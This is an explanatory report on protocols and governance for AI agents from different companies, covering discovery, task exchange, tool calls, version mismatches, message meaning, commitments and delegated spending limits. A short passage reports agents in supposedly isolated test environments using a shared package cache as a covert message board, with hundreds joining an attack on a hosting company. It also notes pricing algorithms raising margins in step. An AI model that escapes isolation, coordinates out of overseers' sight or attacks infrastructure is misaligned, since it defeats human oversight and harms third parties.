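# Standards for Interoperating AI Agents and the Problem of Predicting Their Behaviour

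## Agents from different makers on shared infrastructure

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it plan a task, act through tools such as a web browser or a payment service, observe the result and repeat. Companies mostly run these agents on their own systems, for their own staff. But agents from different companies increasingly interact in places that none of those companies controls alone, such as online marketplaces, public websites and code repositories. An agent in these places can commit its owner to a purchase or overwrite someone else's work.

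Engineers usually get products from different makers to work together by writing a standard, and software companies and researchers have begun to do this for agents. A standard for sockets depends on plugs keeping their shape. Agents are harder to standardize because nobody can reliably predict what one will do with a given task.

### What an agent is and who stands behind it

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a report by Australia's Gradient Institute for the country's industry department, divides an agent into three parts. The model does the planning and reasoning, in the sense that it produces text that would count as planning or reasoning if a person had written it. The "harness" is software that runs the model in a loop, turning its output into actions and the outcomes back into input. It can also stop to ask a person for approval. The "scaffold"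 adds tools, memory and access to other services. This definition requires the loop, so a program that only sends one question to a model and prints the answer is not an agent.

Several organisations can be involved in providing one agent. Suppose a bank offers its customers an agent that pays their bills. The AI company that trained the model is the developer, the bank that put the agent into use is the deployer, and the customer on whose behalf the agent pays is the principal. One company can fill all three roles, but many now buy agents from specialist suppliers, so a fault may lie with a firm that the other side of the deal has never heard of. The other side may also have an agent. From the customer's point of view, this is a counterparty agent, meaning one that acts for somebody else.

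*MPAC* (Qian, Fang and Li, 2026) calls a setting multi-principal when two or more independent principals each have an agent in it and none has authority over another's agent. A manager can settle any clash between two agents inside one company, but nobody can do this when the agents belong to different companies. Those agents may also have different goals, different safety rules and reasons to misreport what they know.

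### How agents affect each other without a message

Shared infrastructure is any network, platform, service or resource through which agents of different principals affect each other. Examples are a marketplace and a folder that two agents can both write to. Agents can affect each other there without exchanging messages. Qian and colleagues describe two engineers whose coding agents work on the same repository. One agent fixes a security bug in the login code while the other tidies up the same files. Neither agent is told about the other, so they may overwrite each other's changes or, worse, leave a merged version that looks fine but is internally inconsistent.

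Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of contact directly in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*. They gave four agents short arithmetic problems and a store where each could save named values. The instructions presented the store as the agent's own scratch space and mentioned no other agents. Two of the four each held half of one problem. In one run, the first agent had to add up the digits of 861298, which gives 34, and the second the digits of 659838, which gives 39. Both were told that the final answer was the product of the two sums, but neither had the other's number. Each saved its result, listed the store again, found an entry it had not written, read it and submitted 1326.

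With a shared store, both agents got the right answer in 49 of 50 runs, and in 47 of 50 when a second researcher rebuilt the experiment independently. With private stores, they did so in 0 of 50 runs in both versions. The behaviour also depended on one ordinary sentence in the instructions, "check your workspace again before submitting". OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra read another agent's entry in 50 of 50 runs with that sentence and in 1 of 50 after the researchers deleted it. The task wording made the exchange easy by giving both agents the same names for the two halves, but someone who had read only the instructions would have had no reason to expect any contact between the agents.

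Agents can also interfere with each other by accident. In the same run, the two remaining agents were working on unrelated sums, but both saved a result under the name "eighth_term". The second agent's result overwrote the first's, so when the first agent looked up its result, it got 77 instead of 52. It noticed the error and submitted 52, but it could have missed the mistake.

A similar case occurred outside the laboratory in July 2026. Abrahamsson and colleagues, citing an investigation by the evaluation group METR, report that agents in OpenAI test environments that were meant to be isolated noticed each other's traces in a shared cache of software packages. The agents began using the cache as a message board, though nobody had built it for that purpose. The investigators counted roughly 1,200 agents on it within a week, about 700 of which took part in an attack on the infrastructure of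 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Prices are also a channel. Reid and colleagues cite research by Assad and colleagues on German petrol stations, where margins in local markets with two or three competitors rose by roughly 36% after the stations adopted pricing algorithms. Those algorithms were simpler than today's agents and had no way to communicate, but they only had to observe each other's prices.

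A rule that covers only the messages between agents will miss part of what passes between them. Often only the operator of the shared store, cache or marketplace can notice the rest.

### Three settings

Who can address the problem depends on which rules the agents share. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three settings, based on the minimum set of rules that any two interacting agents have in common.

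Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. A typical case is an IT help desk where one agent sorts tickets and another resets passwords. The organisation can impose any control it likes on the agents and the systems they run on. It trusts the agents based on their provenance, because it chose and configured each one itself. However, an organisation can easily believe it is in this setting when it is not. For example, a company that builds a service agent for human customers leaves this setting as soon as a customer sends their own agent to the help page.

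Federated governance begins when several organisations accept a common framework. They may negotiate it themselves, or a platform operator may set the terms for all participants. Each organisation still controls only its own agents, while the framework governs what passes between organisations, partly through contracts and partly through infrastructure that can, for instance, reject a message in the wrong format. The framework also mediates trust between parties who do not know each other. Reid and colleagues compare this to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which is routine even though it involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems, because both countries follow the rules of one international body. Two divisions of one business can also count as separate organisations if neither can give the other orders.

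In an open environment, no common rules bind the agents. A deployer can do little more than restrict its own agent and choose whom it deals with. It can trust another party only on the basis of something it can verify. Good behaviour is weak evidence, since a hostile party can behave well for as long as that serves its interests, so Reid and colleagues advise deployers to treat every counterparty as a possible adversary. They see two ways to operate. One is to narrow what the agent can do until little can go wrong, which makes it less useful. The other is to join voluntary standards, with shared registries where agents can check each other's identity and record. In August 2026 they judged those registries largely immature.

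*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) makes nearly the same distinction. It counts agents as members of a society only if a platform or system sets rules for them and imposes consequences for breaking those rules. Agents that roam the internet for their users, without common norms or a way to resolve disputes, do not qualify, however often they interact.

An agent's setting depends on where its deployer chooses to send it, not on its abilities. The same purchasing agent could work in all three settings.

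Companies deliberately connect agents less often than the talk about agents suggests. Reid and colleagues consulted people from online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and agent start-ups, and found that such connections were still rare in mid-2026. Companies used agents to help their own staff with code, research and scheduling, or put tightly restricted ones in front of customers. Where a system had several agents, one usually handed the whole case to the next and stopped. In trade, often only one side used an agent. The firm Pactum, for example, runs agents that negotiate with Walmart's suppliers, but the suppliers are still represented by people.

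Reid and colleagues thank ten people for these consultations, so the finding is an informed impression of a young market. It also covers only the connections that companies planned. Agents working for different employees already encountered each other in shared documents, calendars and code, and customers' personal agents had begun to contact service desks meant for people, all without anyone deciding to connect them.

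### Interoperability and coordination

Interoperability is the ability of separately built systems to exchange messages and use them. ISO/IEC (2019), a standard for connected devices, distinguishes transport, syntactic, semantic and behavioural interoperability, among others. Roughly, these require that the message arrives, that the receiver can parse it, that both sides mean the same thing by it, and that what follows is what they expected. Semantic interoperability fails more easily than one might think. Reid and colleagues note that two companies can share a form with a field called "deadline" and attach different meanings to it. If one means the day the goods leave the warehouse and the other means the day they arrive, the delivery is late even though every message is valid.

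*The Interdisciplinary Study of Coordination*, a 1994 survey by Malone and Crowston, defines coordination as managing the dependencies among activities. For agents of different principals, coordination means acting so that their joint result is acceptable. They can exchange messages flawlessly and still fail to do this.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market at Microsoft in which customers' agents search for businesses, question the businesses' agents, receive offers and pay. The protocol (the agreed rules for the form and order of messages) fixed only how an agent talks to the platform, so a simple rule-based program could trade alongside an advanced language model. This is about as interoperable as agents can be, yet every model tested leaned heavily towards the first offer it received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to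 a business as a better offer.

Agents can also trade competently but serve people badly because they know too little about them. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees of the AI company each gave away a book and sent an agent to find them another, after chatting for about five minutes about their tastes. The agents' rankings of ten books agreed with their owners' on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. Anthropic found that the market fell short more because of this missing information than because of poor trading.

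Existing agent protocols mostly serve interoperability. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) calls them scaffolding for it, and gives the example of an agent that halts mid-task and leaves a database half updated, when the protocols provide no way to roll back the changes. Kang and Diponegoro (2026), in *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, compared five protocols and found that none lets a group of agents vote or keeps a record of dissent. This gap matters more where agents have to reach a decision together than in a marketplace, which can do without votes.

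A standard can set rules for broadly four things. It can specify the form of messages, including which fields an offer contains and what may follow it. It can specify how agents are identified, so that others can check which agent they are dealing with and which principal answers for it. It can specify permissions, which say what the agent may do, with whose money and up to what amount. It can also try to control conduct, for instance by forbidding agents to lie about stock or to keep prices high in step with a rival.

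Some of these are easier to check than others. Software can test the form of a message as it arrives, verify a credential if everyone trusts the issuer, and block a payment above a limit. But an offer can be in perfect form, come from an identified agent, stay within every limit and still contain a lie. The unpredictability of agents causes the most trouble for rules on conduct, because those rules have to hold in situations that nobody listed in advance.

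### A purchase with three agents

Everything that follows uses one example, adapted from a case in Reid and colleagues. A company needs server hardware, so it authorises a purchasing agent to spend up to $20,000 and sends it to an online marketplace. Two sellers offer suitable machines, and each has an agent that quotes prices, negotiates and accepts orders. A different firm built each of the three agents. A fourth firm runs the marketplace, which provides search, carries messages and handles payment. The buyer and both sellers have accepted the marketplace's terms, so the setting is federated.

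Nobody in this arrangement has all the information. The buyer does not know what price the sellers would accept, and the sellers do not know the buyer's budget. The sellers' two agents never write to each other, but each can see the price the other lists. The marketplace can see every message and payment that passes through it, but not the instructions behind them or which model produced them. The model may matter a good deal. When Anthropic re-ran its book market with different models and different instructions, the choice of model affected the outcome of an agent's negotiations more than the instructions did.

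The buyer wants to know that an accepted price is final, the sellers want to know that the purchasing agent has the authority to buy, and the marketplace wants to know that none of the three will drive away the others' customers. What must each party know about the others' agents for the arrangement to work?

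## How agents find each other and exchange tasks

The purchasing agent has to find the two sellers, ask each for a price and place an order. Three specifications cover these steps. Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD) is a proposed way to search for agents and tools. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, governs how one agent gives work to another. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, governs how an agent uses a tool such as a database or a payment service. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, now hosts A2A and MCP.

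### Finding a seller

If the purchasing agent already knows a seller's domain, it can fetch the seller's Agent Card, a short file at a fixed path on that domain. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, a guide for programmers, explains that the card identifies the agent and lists what it can do, where to send requests and how to log in. A shortened card for the first seller might look like this:

```json
{
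  "name": "Seller A sales agent",
  "supportedInterfaces": [
    {"url": "...", "protocolBinding": "JSONRPC", "protocolVersion": "1.0"}
  ],
  "capabilities": {"pushNotifications": false},
  "skills": [{"id": "quote", "description": "Quotes prices for rack servers"}]
}
```

The buyer's software uses the first interface on the list that it supports. A2A requires the seller to abide by some of what the card lists. For example, this card offers no push notifications, so the seller's agent must answer any request for them with a specified error. But the seller describes its own skills in free text, and other agents read that text when they decide where to send work. Ghumare compares part of this text to product copy. Sellers can sign their cards as of version 1.0, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026). Other agents can use a signature to check who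 issued a card, but not whether the description is true.

A purchasing agent that doesn't have a seller's address needs a way to search for one. *ARD Specification* (Bu, Guha and Smith, 2026) notes that people currently have to install each agent in advance, and that most language models choose a tool by reading every tool's description at once. Neither method works with thousands of agents. Under ARD, sellers publish descriptions on their own domains, search services index them, and the purchasing agent sends a query such as "rack servers, delivery within two weeks".

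Version 0.91, from August 2026, is still a proposal. It defines a search operation and makes browsing and listing optional. Its guidance on how a service processes a query is not binding, so each service can largely rank sellers as it likes. The ranking could matter a great deal, because the agents in Microsoft's simulated market strongly favoured the first offer they received.

### Asking for a quote

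The buyer's agent cannot see which model the seller's agent runs on, which tools it has or what it plans to do. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* calls this "opaque execution" and treats it as a design principle. Companies can therefore trade through agents without revealing how those agents work. The buyer's agent sends a message:

```json
{"message": {
  "role": "ROLE_USER",
  "messageId": "msg-1",
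  "parts": [{"text": "Price for two rack servers? Deadline 14 March."}]
}}
```

"ROLE_USER" marks the side making the request, which here is a program. The seller's agent can reply with a single message or open a task. A task has an identifier, a history and a state, and it may produce "artifacts", A2A's word for the results of the work.

Ghumare counts nine task states, one of which is a technical placeholder. Two describe active work (submitted and working) and two describe a pause (input required and authorisation required). The other four are final: completed, failed, cancelled and rejected. Suppose the seller's agent opens a task and starts working, then pauses to ask how deep the buyer's racks are. The buyer's agent answers under the same task identifier, and the work resumes. While it continues, the buyer may receive this update:

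```json
{"statusUpdate": {
  "taskId": "task-52", "contextId": "ctx-8",
  "status": {"state": "TASK_STATE_WORKING"}
}}
```

The seller's agent then sends the quote as an artifact and marks the task as completed. The artifact's main content might be `{"quote_id": "q-310", "price_usd": 18400, "deadline": "2027-03-14"}`.

Under A2A, the seller's software must return a named error if the buyer writes to a finished task or tries to cancel it. The buyer can ask for updates at intervals, keep a connection open to receive them, or register an address for the seller's software to send them to. If it registers an address, the buyer's software must check that it created the task each update refers to. It should also be prepared to receive the same update twice, since it might otherwise treat a repeated "completed" as a second quote and order the servers twice.

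A2A specifies much less about the deal itself. It does not define a quote or settle whether the price binds the seller, or for how long. The state "completed" is only the seller's own report. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* points out that hiding the agents' internals makes it harder to verify what happened and to decide who is liable when something goes wrong.

### Placing the order

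The marketplace handles payment and can offer this service to agents as a tool over MCP. *A Comparative Study of MCP and A2A for Inter-Agent Coordination* (2026) explains that tools have their own protocol because using one mostly takes a well-structured call, whereas dealing with another agent can involve negotiation over several turns.

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the July 2026 specification, sets out the steps. The agent asks the marketplace's server for a list of tools, each of which comes with a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema, meaning a formal definition of the inputs it accepts. It then calls one. Without the version and client details that every request must carry, the call could look like this:

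```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "place_order",
   "arguments": {"quote_id": "q-310", "amount_usd": 18400,
                 "authorised": true}}}
```

The server must check inputs, control access and limit the rate of calls. If it has published a schema for its results, they must match it. A call to a tool that does not exist produces a protocol error, which a model can rarely fix, whereas an expired quote produces an ordinary result with an error flag and an explanation, so the model can read what went wrong and try again.

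The specification separates what an implementer "must" do from what it "should" do. Asking a person to confirm a sensitive operation is only a "should", so a purchasing agent can spend $18,400 without asking anyone and still conform. A stricter marketplace can have its server respond to the call by requesting more input, such as a confirmation. The buyer's software then repeats the call with the answer attached, but the server receives only the answer, which does not show whether a person gave it.

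The agent also has to keep track of the purchase. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project announced that its July version removed sessions, which used to tie a series of calls together. If an order takes several calls, the server now gives the model an identifier for the basket, and the model passes it back with each later call. This lets any of the marketplace's machines handle any request, but the model must copy the identifier correctly.

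### When old and new versions meet

The steps above work only if both sides use the same version of the protocol or can translate between versions. A2A's maintainers froze version 1.0 in March 2026, and it is incompatible with version 0.3 in many small ways. They had moved the protocol's definitions to Protocol Buffers, a format for describing data, which changed the way many values are written in messages.

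| | Version 0.3 | Version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Address on the Agent Card | a single `url` | a list, `supportedInterfaces` |
| Role of the requesting side | `"user"` | `"ROLE_USER"` |
| A piece of text | `{"kind": "text", "text": "..."}` | `{"text": "..."}` |
| State of a task under way | `"working"` | `"TASK_STATE_WORKING"` |

*The A2A 1.0 Milestone*, a post on Google's developer forum, reports a test that paired an old and a new A2A client with each of three servers: an old one, a new one, and a new one with compatibility mode switched on. Five of the six pairs worked. The old client failed with the new server that lacked compatibility mode because it could not find the `url` field in the Agent Card it fetched. It stopped with an error before sending any message.

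The compatibility mode is off by default. To enable it, an operator has to list a second interface for version 0.3 in the Agent Card and turn on a setting that makes the server translate old messages. Even then, some platforms keep their own copy of an agent's card, which goes out of date when the operator changes the original. The post gives Google's Gemini Enterprise as an example.

The test used A2A's official software kits on both sides and an agent that only returned a greeting. It did not cover programs that companies had written themselves. These could fail without stopping with an error, which would make the problem much harder to notice and deal with. Suppose a buyer's program checks the task every minute until the state equals "completed". A 1.0 server reports "TASK_STATE_COMPLETED", so the strings never match and the program keeps checking long after the quote is ready. If the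 program treats any unfamiliar state as a failure, it might instead order from the other seller.

A2A guards against this by requiring a client to state its protocol version with every request. A server treats a request without one as version 0.3. A server that handles only 1.0 should therefore reject an old client's request with a version error, even if the client found the address without reading the card.

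Agents will probably use different protocol versions for a while. The second part of Ghumare's guide, in the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A v1.0* series, notes that the official JavaScript kit reached 1.0 four months after the specification froze, and that the project's six language kits are released at different times. The search company Vectara's *A2A Protocol* documentation describes a service that still uses version 0.3. MCP's maintainers now promise at least twelve months between deprecating a feature and removing it.

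These differences are a nuisance, but engineers know how to fix them. "Working" and "TASK_STATE_WORKING" mean the same thing, so a few lines of code can convert one to the other. Such a conversion doesn't help when two agents use the same word to mean different things.

### Valid messages with different meanings

The quote's "deadline" of 14 March could cause the misunderstanding described earlier, where the buyer expects the goods to arrive by that date and the seller expects only to dispatch them. The order's "authorised" field is worse because it can be read in at least three ways. The purchasing agent may set it to true because its principal gave it a $20,000 budget. The marketplace may take it to mean that a person approved this particular order. The seller may take it to mean that the payment has cleared and the goods can ship. A2A's "completed" is also ambiguous. The seller's agent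 uses it to report that the quote is finished, but a buyer's agent could take it to mean that the sale is finished.

*A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2025) argues that A2A and MCP standardize the structure of messages but not their meaning. In its example, any compliant agent can parse a request to book a flight, but the details are in ordinary language. The protocol has no rules for interpreting them, so the receiving agent's language model has to infer what they mean.

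Language models are good at this kind of guessing, whereas earlier software would have failed on any unfamiliar phrase. They can also ask for clarification, using A2A's "input required" state. But an agent asks only if it notices the ambiguity, and "deadline" doesn't look ambiguous to either agent, so a plausible guess can hide the misunderstanding until the servers arrive late.

A schema can define its fields more precisely, for instance by replacing "deadline" with "latest arrival at the buyer's address", but someone then has to get every seller to adopt the new field and use it the same way. *CBCL* (2026), a proposal for a new agent language, notes that Thomas Gruber's work on shared vocabularies in the 1990s provided a way to write definitions down, but the parties still had to agree on them outside the protocol.

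### Messages defined by belief and intention

Researchers in the 1990s tried to standardize part of what agents' messages mean, starting from speech act theory, a branch of philosophy that treats speaking as action. *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols* (2025) illustrates the idea with football. When a referee calls "foul", there is a foul and the game changes, but a player who shouts the same word can't do this. The effect of an utterance depends on its words, the kind of act it is, and who performs it.

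Each message in the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML) began with a "performative", a word such as "tell" or "ask-if" that named the act the sender was performing. For example, a seller's agent could tell a buyer's agent that an item was in stock by sending `(tell :sender seller :receiver buyer :content "in stock")`. Groups could add their own performatives, and the language split into dialects.

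The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA) then produced a stricter successor, the FIPA Agent Communication Language (FIPA-ACL). As *CoordX Types* (2026) describes it, the standard defined 22 communicative acts in a formal logic of mental attitudes. It did not fix the language of a message's content. A message could name the vocabulary it used, but this did not ensure that both sides understood the vocabulary the same way.

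FIPA defined each act by a condition on the sender's state of mind and an intended effect on the receiver's. An agent may "inform" another that a server is in stock only if it believes this and does not believe that the other already has a view. The intended effect is that the receiver comes to believe it too. Applied strictly, the condition would stop a seller from closing a deal with "so the price is $18,400", because the buyer already knows the price. The definition also relies on senders being honest, which is reasonable within one company's system but not among sellers competing for an order.

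The larger problem is checking whether an agent follows the standard. Wooldridge (1999), in *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language*, defines this as determining whether a program respects the language's defined meanings whenever it sends a message. The form of the messages is trivial to check, but checking the meaning of "inform" requires a proof that the program believes what it sends, and nobody knew how to attribute the kind of beliefs FIPA described to a program.

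Wooldridge's solution was to replace belief with knowledge defined by the program's states. Agent *i* knows *p* in state *g* when *p* holds in every possible state *g′* of the whole system that *i* cannot tell apart from *g*, meaning that *i*'s own memory and position in its code are the same in both. For example, an agent knows that a server is in stock if this is true in every such state. The definition is precise, and for a small program with known code one can prove that it holds.

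The method is of little use to our buyer, because the seller keeps its code private and the agent's behaviour depends on a language model that nobody can analyse in this way. Even with full access, the proof would have to cover every situation in which the agent might send the message. It would also fail whenever the stock database could be out of date, because the database could then show an item in stock when the shelf is empty.

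In *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, Singh reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. He argued that outsiders cannot check an agent's beliefs without access to its construction, and that even complete knowledge of its construction would not settle what it believes. *CBCL* cites later research that supports this objection, showing that when a language model turns its internal state into words, many different states can lead to the same words, so a receiver can't work back from a sentence to the state behind it.

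### Public commitments

Singh also objected to basing meaning on private beliefs. Raising a hand at an auction makes a bid, and pressing "submit" on a shopping site authorises a charge, whatever the person intended. The surrounding institution determines what each act counts as.

Singh therefore defined messages by the commitments they create. A commitment, written C(*x*, *y*, *G*, *p*), has a debtor *x*, a creditor *y* to whom *x* owes something, a context *G* in which the commitment holds, and a condition *p*. If the seller's agent promises delivery by 14 March, the seller is the debtor, the buyer is the creditor, the marketplace is the context and delivery by that date is the condition. An observer such as the marketplace can list these commitments and cross each one off when the debtor fulfils it. If the goods haven't arrived by 14 March, the observer can tell that the seller has broken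 its commitment without knowing what the seller's agent believed.

Statements of fact create commitments too. According to Singh, a sender who tells someone that a server is in stock makes three commitments: that the statement is true, that the sender believes it, and that the sender has good reason to know. The buyer can test the first by ordering the server. Singh conceded that nobody can reliably check the second, sincerity, in open systems. An outside authority, which for Singh is the context *G*, must rule on claims that depend on an institution, such as whether a seller is authorized to cancel an order.

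Commitments also allow more flexibility than a fixed sequence of messages. *The Civilization Framework* (2026) describes later systems, known as commitment machines, that define a protocol by what the parties owe each other. If the seller promises a price before the buyer asks for one, a rigid protocol would treat the message as an error, but a commitment machine records the promise. If a party breaks a commitment, further rules can apply, such as one that a seller who misses the agreed date owes a refund.

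### Commitments between language-model agents

Singh wrote this more than two decades before language-model agents, but his central idea suits them well. The marketplace can keep its list without knowing how the agents work internally, which A2A hides anyway. The seller would still be bound by its promise to deliver even if it replaced its model.

The scheme depends on identifying which messages are promises. Singh could assume this was possible because agent languages labelled every message with its type. *G2CP* (2026) observes that today's agents typically use ordinary language instead, which makes their messages less precise and harder to verify. An A2A message can consist entirely of free text, with no standard field that marks it as an offer, a promise or a passing remark. If the seller's agent writes "we can probably have them with you by the 14th", it is unclear whether it has made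 a promise. The marketplace could use another language model to decide, but the buyer's model might classify the sentence differently, and the two sides would again be relying on private interpretations.

A more workable arrangement is to let the agents haggle in ordinary language but require a structured message for anything binding. The marketplace's terms could provide that only an offer with a price, a quantity, an arrival date and an expiry time commits the seller. *The Civilization Framework* lists several recent systems that move in this direction, including certificates that record a commitment in a fixed format. *G2CP* has agents refer to entries in a shared database instead of describing things in words. Requiring structured messages gives up some of the flexibility that makes language models attractive, but only for binding commitments.

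This structure still leaves the condition *p* open to dispute. A record that the seller must "deliver by 14 March" is no clearer than the original deadline field until somebody defines delivery. The marketplace operator can define it, because the buyer and sellers have accepted its terms and it can rule on disputes. Two agents that meet on the open internet have no such operator. They can use Singh's proposal to record what they owe, but it doesn't provide anyone to interpret the record.

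Commitments are also a weaker guide to the seller's future behaviour than a buyer might hope. In a conventional program, the designer can link the code that sends a promise to the code that books the delivery. A language model can write a clear promise without any such link, and the agent may forget or contradict it an hour later. The buyer can use the list of commitments to establish afterwards that the seller failed, which is useful for refunds and reputations, but not to predict the failure.

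*The Civilization Framework* criticises even the most advanced commitment systems because in them agents make commitments to each other. An agent that promises to deliver servers has no money to refund and no reputation apart from that of the company behind it. Its promise is worth something to the buyer only if it binds the seller's company, which depends on whether the company authorised the agent to make it.

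## Setting limits that hold across organisations

The seller has the same worry about the buyer. It has little reason to rely on the $18,400 offer unless a real company has authorised the purchasing agent to spend that much. The buyer's company also wants its spending limit to hold if the agent misreads its instructions or a seller's agent persuades it to accept a bad deal.

### How authority reaches an agent

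Checking an agent's authority involves authentication, which establishes who the agent is and whom it acts for, and authorisation, which establishes what it may do. Web services already do both for ordinary apps. The OAuth 2.0 standard lets a user allow a calendar app to read flight times from an airline's site without giving the app a password, and the permission lasts after the user logs off. OpenID Connect extends OAuth with a signed record of who the user is.

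South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose extending these standards to agents. The user first logs in to an identity provider, which issues an ID token, a signed file that identifies the user. The user then registers the agent, which gets an ID token of its own. Finally the user signs a delegation token, which refers to both ID tokens and sets out what the agent may do. In our example, the user is an employee with authority to spend the company's money. A simplified delegation token might look like this:

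```json
{
  "user_token": "fingerprint of the employee's ID token",
  "agent_token": "fingerprint of the purchasing agent's ID token",
  "scope": {"site": "the marketplace", "action": "place_order",
            "max_total_usd": 20000},
  "expires": "2027-02-26T17:00:00Z",
  "revocation_url": "...",
  "signature": "..."
}
```

When the agent places an order, the marketplace can check that the signature is genuine, that the amount is within the limit and that the token has not expired. It can also check the revocation address to see whether the employee has withdrawn the token. If the agent changed 20000 to 50000, the signature would no longer match. The token improves on the `"authorised": true` field in the earlier order, which each party could interpret differently.

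A token can also list what an agent cannot do. South and colleagues give the example of a doctor's agent that logs in to a patient portal with the doctor's ordinary credentials. The portal treats the agent as if it had the doctor's abilities and gives it records that include a video assessment. The agent can only read text, so its diagnosis ignores the video, and the doctor overlooks the standard caveat that not all information was used. If a token had listed this limitation, the portal could have requested a human review.

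In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) call linking an agent to a person or company that the law can hold responsible "identity binding", and compare it to a car's licence plate. A seller dealing with an agent doesn't have to learn the buyer's name, because a trusted intermediary could hold it and release it only when needed, such as for legal action. The link has to apply to a particular instance of an agent, since thousands of customers may be running the same software with different instructions and budgets. Chan and colleagues would also let outside bodies certify facts about an instance, such as which tools it can reach, and withdraw the certificate later.

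*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites industry figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations give agents their own identities. Another 45.6% run them on shared API keys, which are passwords for programs. When several agents share a key, a service can't tell which of them placed an order, and cancelling the key to shut out one agent shuts out the rest.

Even a perfect credential is little guide to how an agent will behave. As Otsuka and colleagues put it, current methods authenticate the container of an agent's identity and not its content. The marketplace can confirm that the purchasing agent is the one the buyer registered, but not that it will keep to its task a minute later. Some researchers want to include a fingerprint of the model in the agent's identity, so that replacing the model invalidates the credential. This would reveal a swap, but an unchanged model can still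 do different things when given the same input twice.

### Passing authority to a second agent

Suppose the purchasing agent asks another firm's freight agent to arrange delivery and lets it spend up to $600 on carriers. The basic rule is that each handover may narrow the permissions but never widen them. If P₀ is the set of things the employee may do, P₁ what the purchasing agent may do and P₂ what the freight agent may do, then P₀ ⊇ P₁ ⊇ P₂. Otsuka and colleagues call this scope attenuation. The freight agent's permission should expire no later than the purchasing agent's, and end if the employee revokes it.

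The formula alone does not limit total spending. An agent with a $10,000 budget could authorise two helpers to spend $10,000 each. Neither would have more authority than the agent, but together they could spend twice its budget. The agent's remaining budget must therefore fall by whatever amount it gives a helper.

A carrier that receives a booking from the freight agent would want to trace it back to the employee. OAuth handles one step of delegation well. There is also a scheme for "on behalf of" tokens, in which an agent presents its own credential with the user's token and receives a new token that names the agent and the user separately. The carrier can then see that an agent is acting for a user, which it couldn't if the agent reused the user's login.

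Otsuka and colleagues found in April 2026 that no production-ready standard let every service in a longer chain verify where the authority came from. One reason is that no widely used token format records the whole chain. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025) proposes such a format. The other reason is that services don't share a vocabulary for permissions. The carrier's software can check that $600 is less than $10,000, but it can't determine whether "book_shipment" falls under "place_order" unless somebody has defined how the two relate. The term "deadline" caused the same problem in the quote.

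### A limit that changed during the negotiation

Even a single agent with a single limit can exceed it if the limit changes during the task. In the original case from Reid and colleagues, server maintenance stretches the negotiation over a few days. Partway through, the buyer's company notices that it authorised $20,000 when it meant $10,000, and corrects the figure in its access management system, the software that records who may do what. But the agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes the deal above the new limit. The company's practical recourse is the marketplace's dispute process.

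Say the employee issues the token on Monday, cuts the limit on Wednesday, and the agent orders on Friday at $18,400. Several designs could have been in place:

| Design | Does it stop Friday's order? |
|---|---|
| The agent checks its limit once, on Monday | No |
| The marketplace checks the token's signature and expiry date | No, because Monday's token is genuine and still in date |
| Tokens last one hour, and the agent must fetch a new one | Yes, because Friday's token carries the $10,000 limit |
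| The agent's software looks up the limit again just before ordering | Yes |
| The marketplace asks the buyer's system whether the token still stands | Yes, if cutting the limit also revoked the token |
| An employee confirms each large order | Probably, if the employee reads the request |
| The order becomes final only after a cooling-off period | Only if somebody at the company notices in time |

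In the second row, the signature proves that the company set a limit of $20,000 at some point, but not that the limit still applies. If the token is long-lived and nobody checks whether it has been revoked, a signature could even make things worse, because it gives the seller good reason to rely on a limit that may be out of date.

Short-lived tokens reduce the problem, but if a token lasts an hour, the old limit can still apply for up to an hour after the employee changes it. Checking the limit with the buyer's system when the order is placed removes nearly all of this delay. If that system is offline, though, the marketplace must either refuse valid orders or accept a limit that may be out of date. I expect most buyers would prefer a refusal for an $18,400 order.

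Someone also has to connect the two systems. In Reid and colleagues' case, the employee corrected the figure, but the correction never reached the agent. Otsuka and colleagues describe one remedy, a token vault. The company keeps the real credential in the vault and gives the agent only a reference to it, which the agent must present each time it acts. A change in the vault then takes effect at the next use, and the company can cut the agent off by cancelling the reference.

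Reid and colleagues recommend that the agent seek confirmation before it commits to the final deal, and that the marketplace offer a cooling-off period. They also suggest that both agents first send a structured acknowledgement of the terms, so that people on each side have something definite to review. These measures take time, and a cooling-off period shifts some of the risk to the seller, who may have set stock aside for a sale that falls through.

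The most reliable design is probably for the marketplace to check the current limit as part of accepting the order, because this works even if the buyer built its agent badly. The marketplace should also keep a running total, since two orders of $9,000 would each fall within a $10,000 limit but together exceed it.

### Working out afterwards who did what

If the order goes through anyway, the buyer will say the limit was $10,000 and the seller will say the agent had authority. The evidence is spread across several companies. The buyer's access system recorded the change on Wednesday, the agent's log shows a single check on Monday, and the marketplace and the seller each have a record of Friday's order. Reid and colleagues call it a broken attribution chain when nobody can join such records across companies.

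They propose three things to prevent this. The companies need a shared way to identify agents, so that "the purchasing agent" refers to the same agent in every log. They also need a log that shows any later tampering, and each company should sign the records of what its own agents did. A signature commits the company to its account of an event, though it doesn't prove that the event happened. If the seller falsely recorded that the buyer had reconfirmed the price, the signed records of the buyer and the marketplace would contradict it, and the seller could not change its record without detection.

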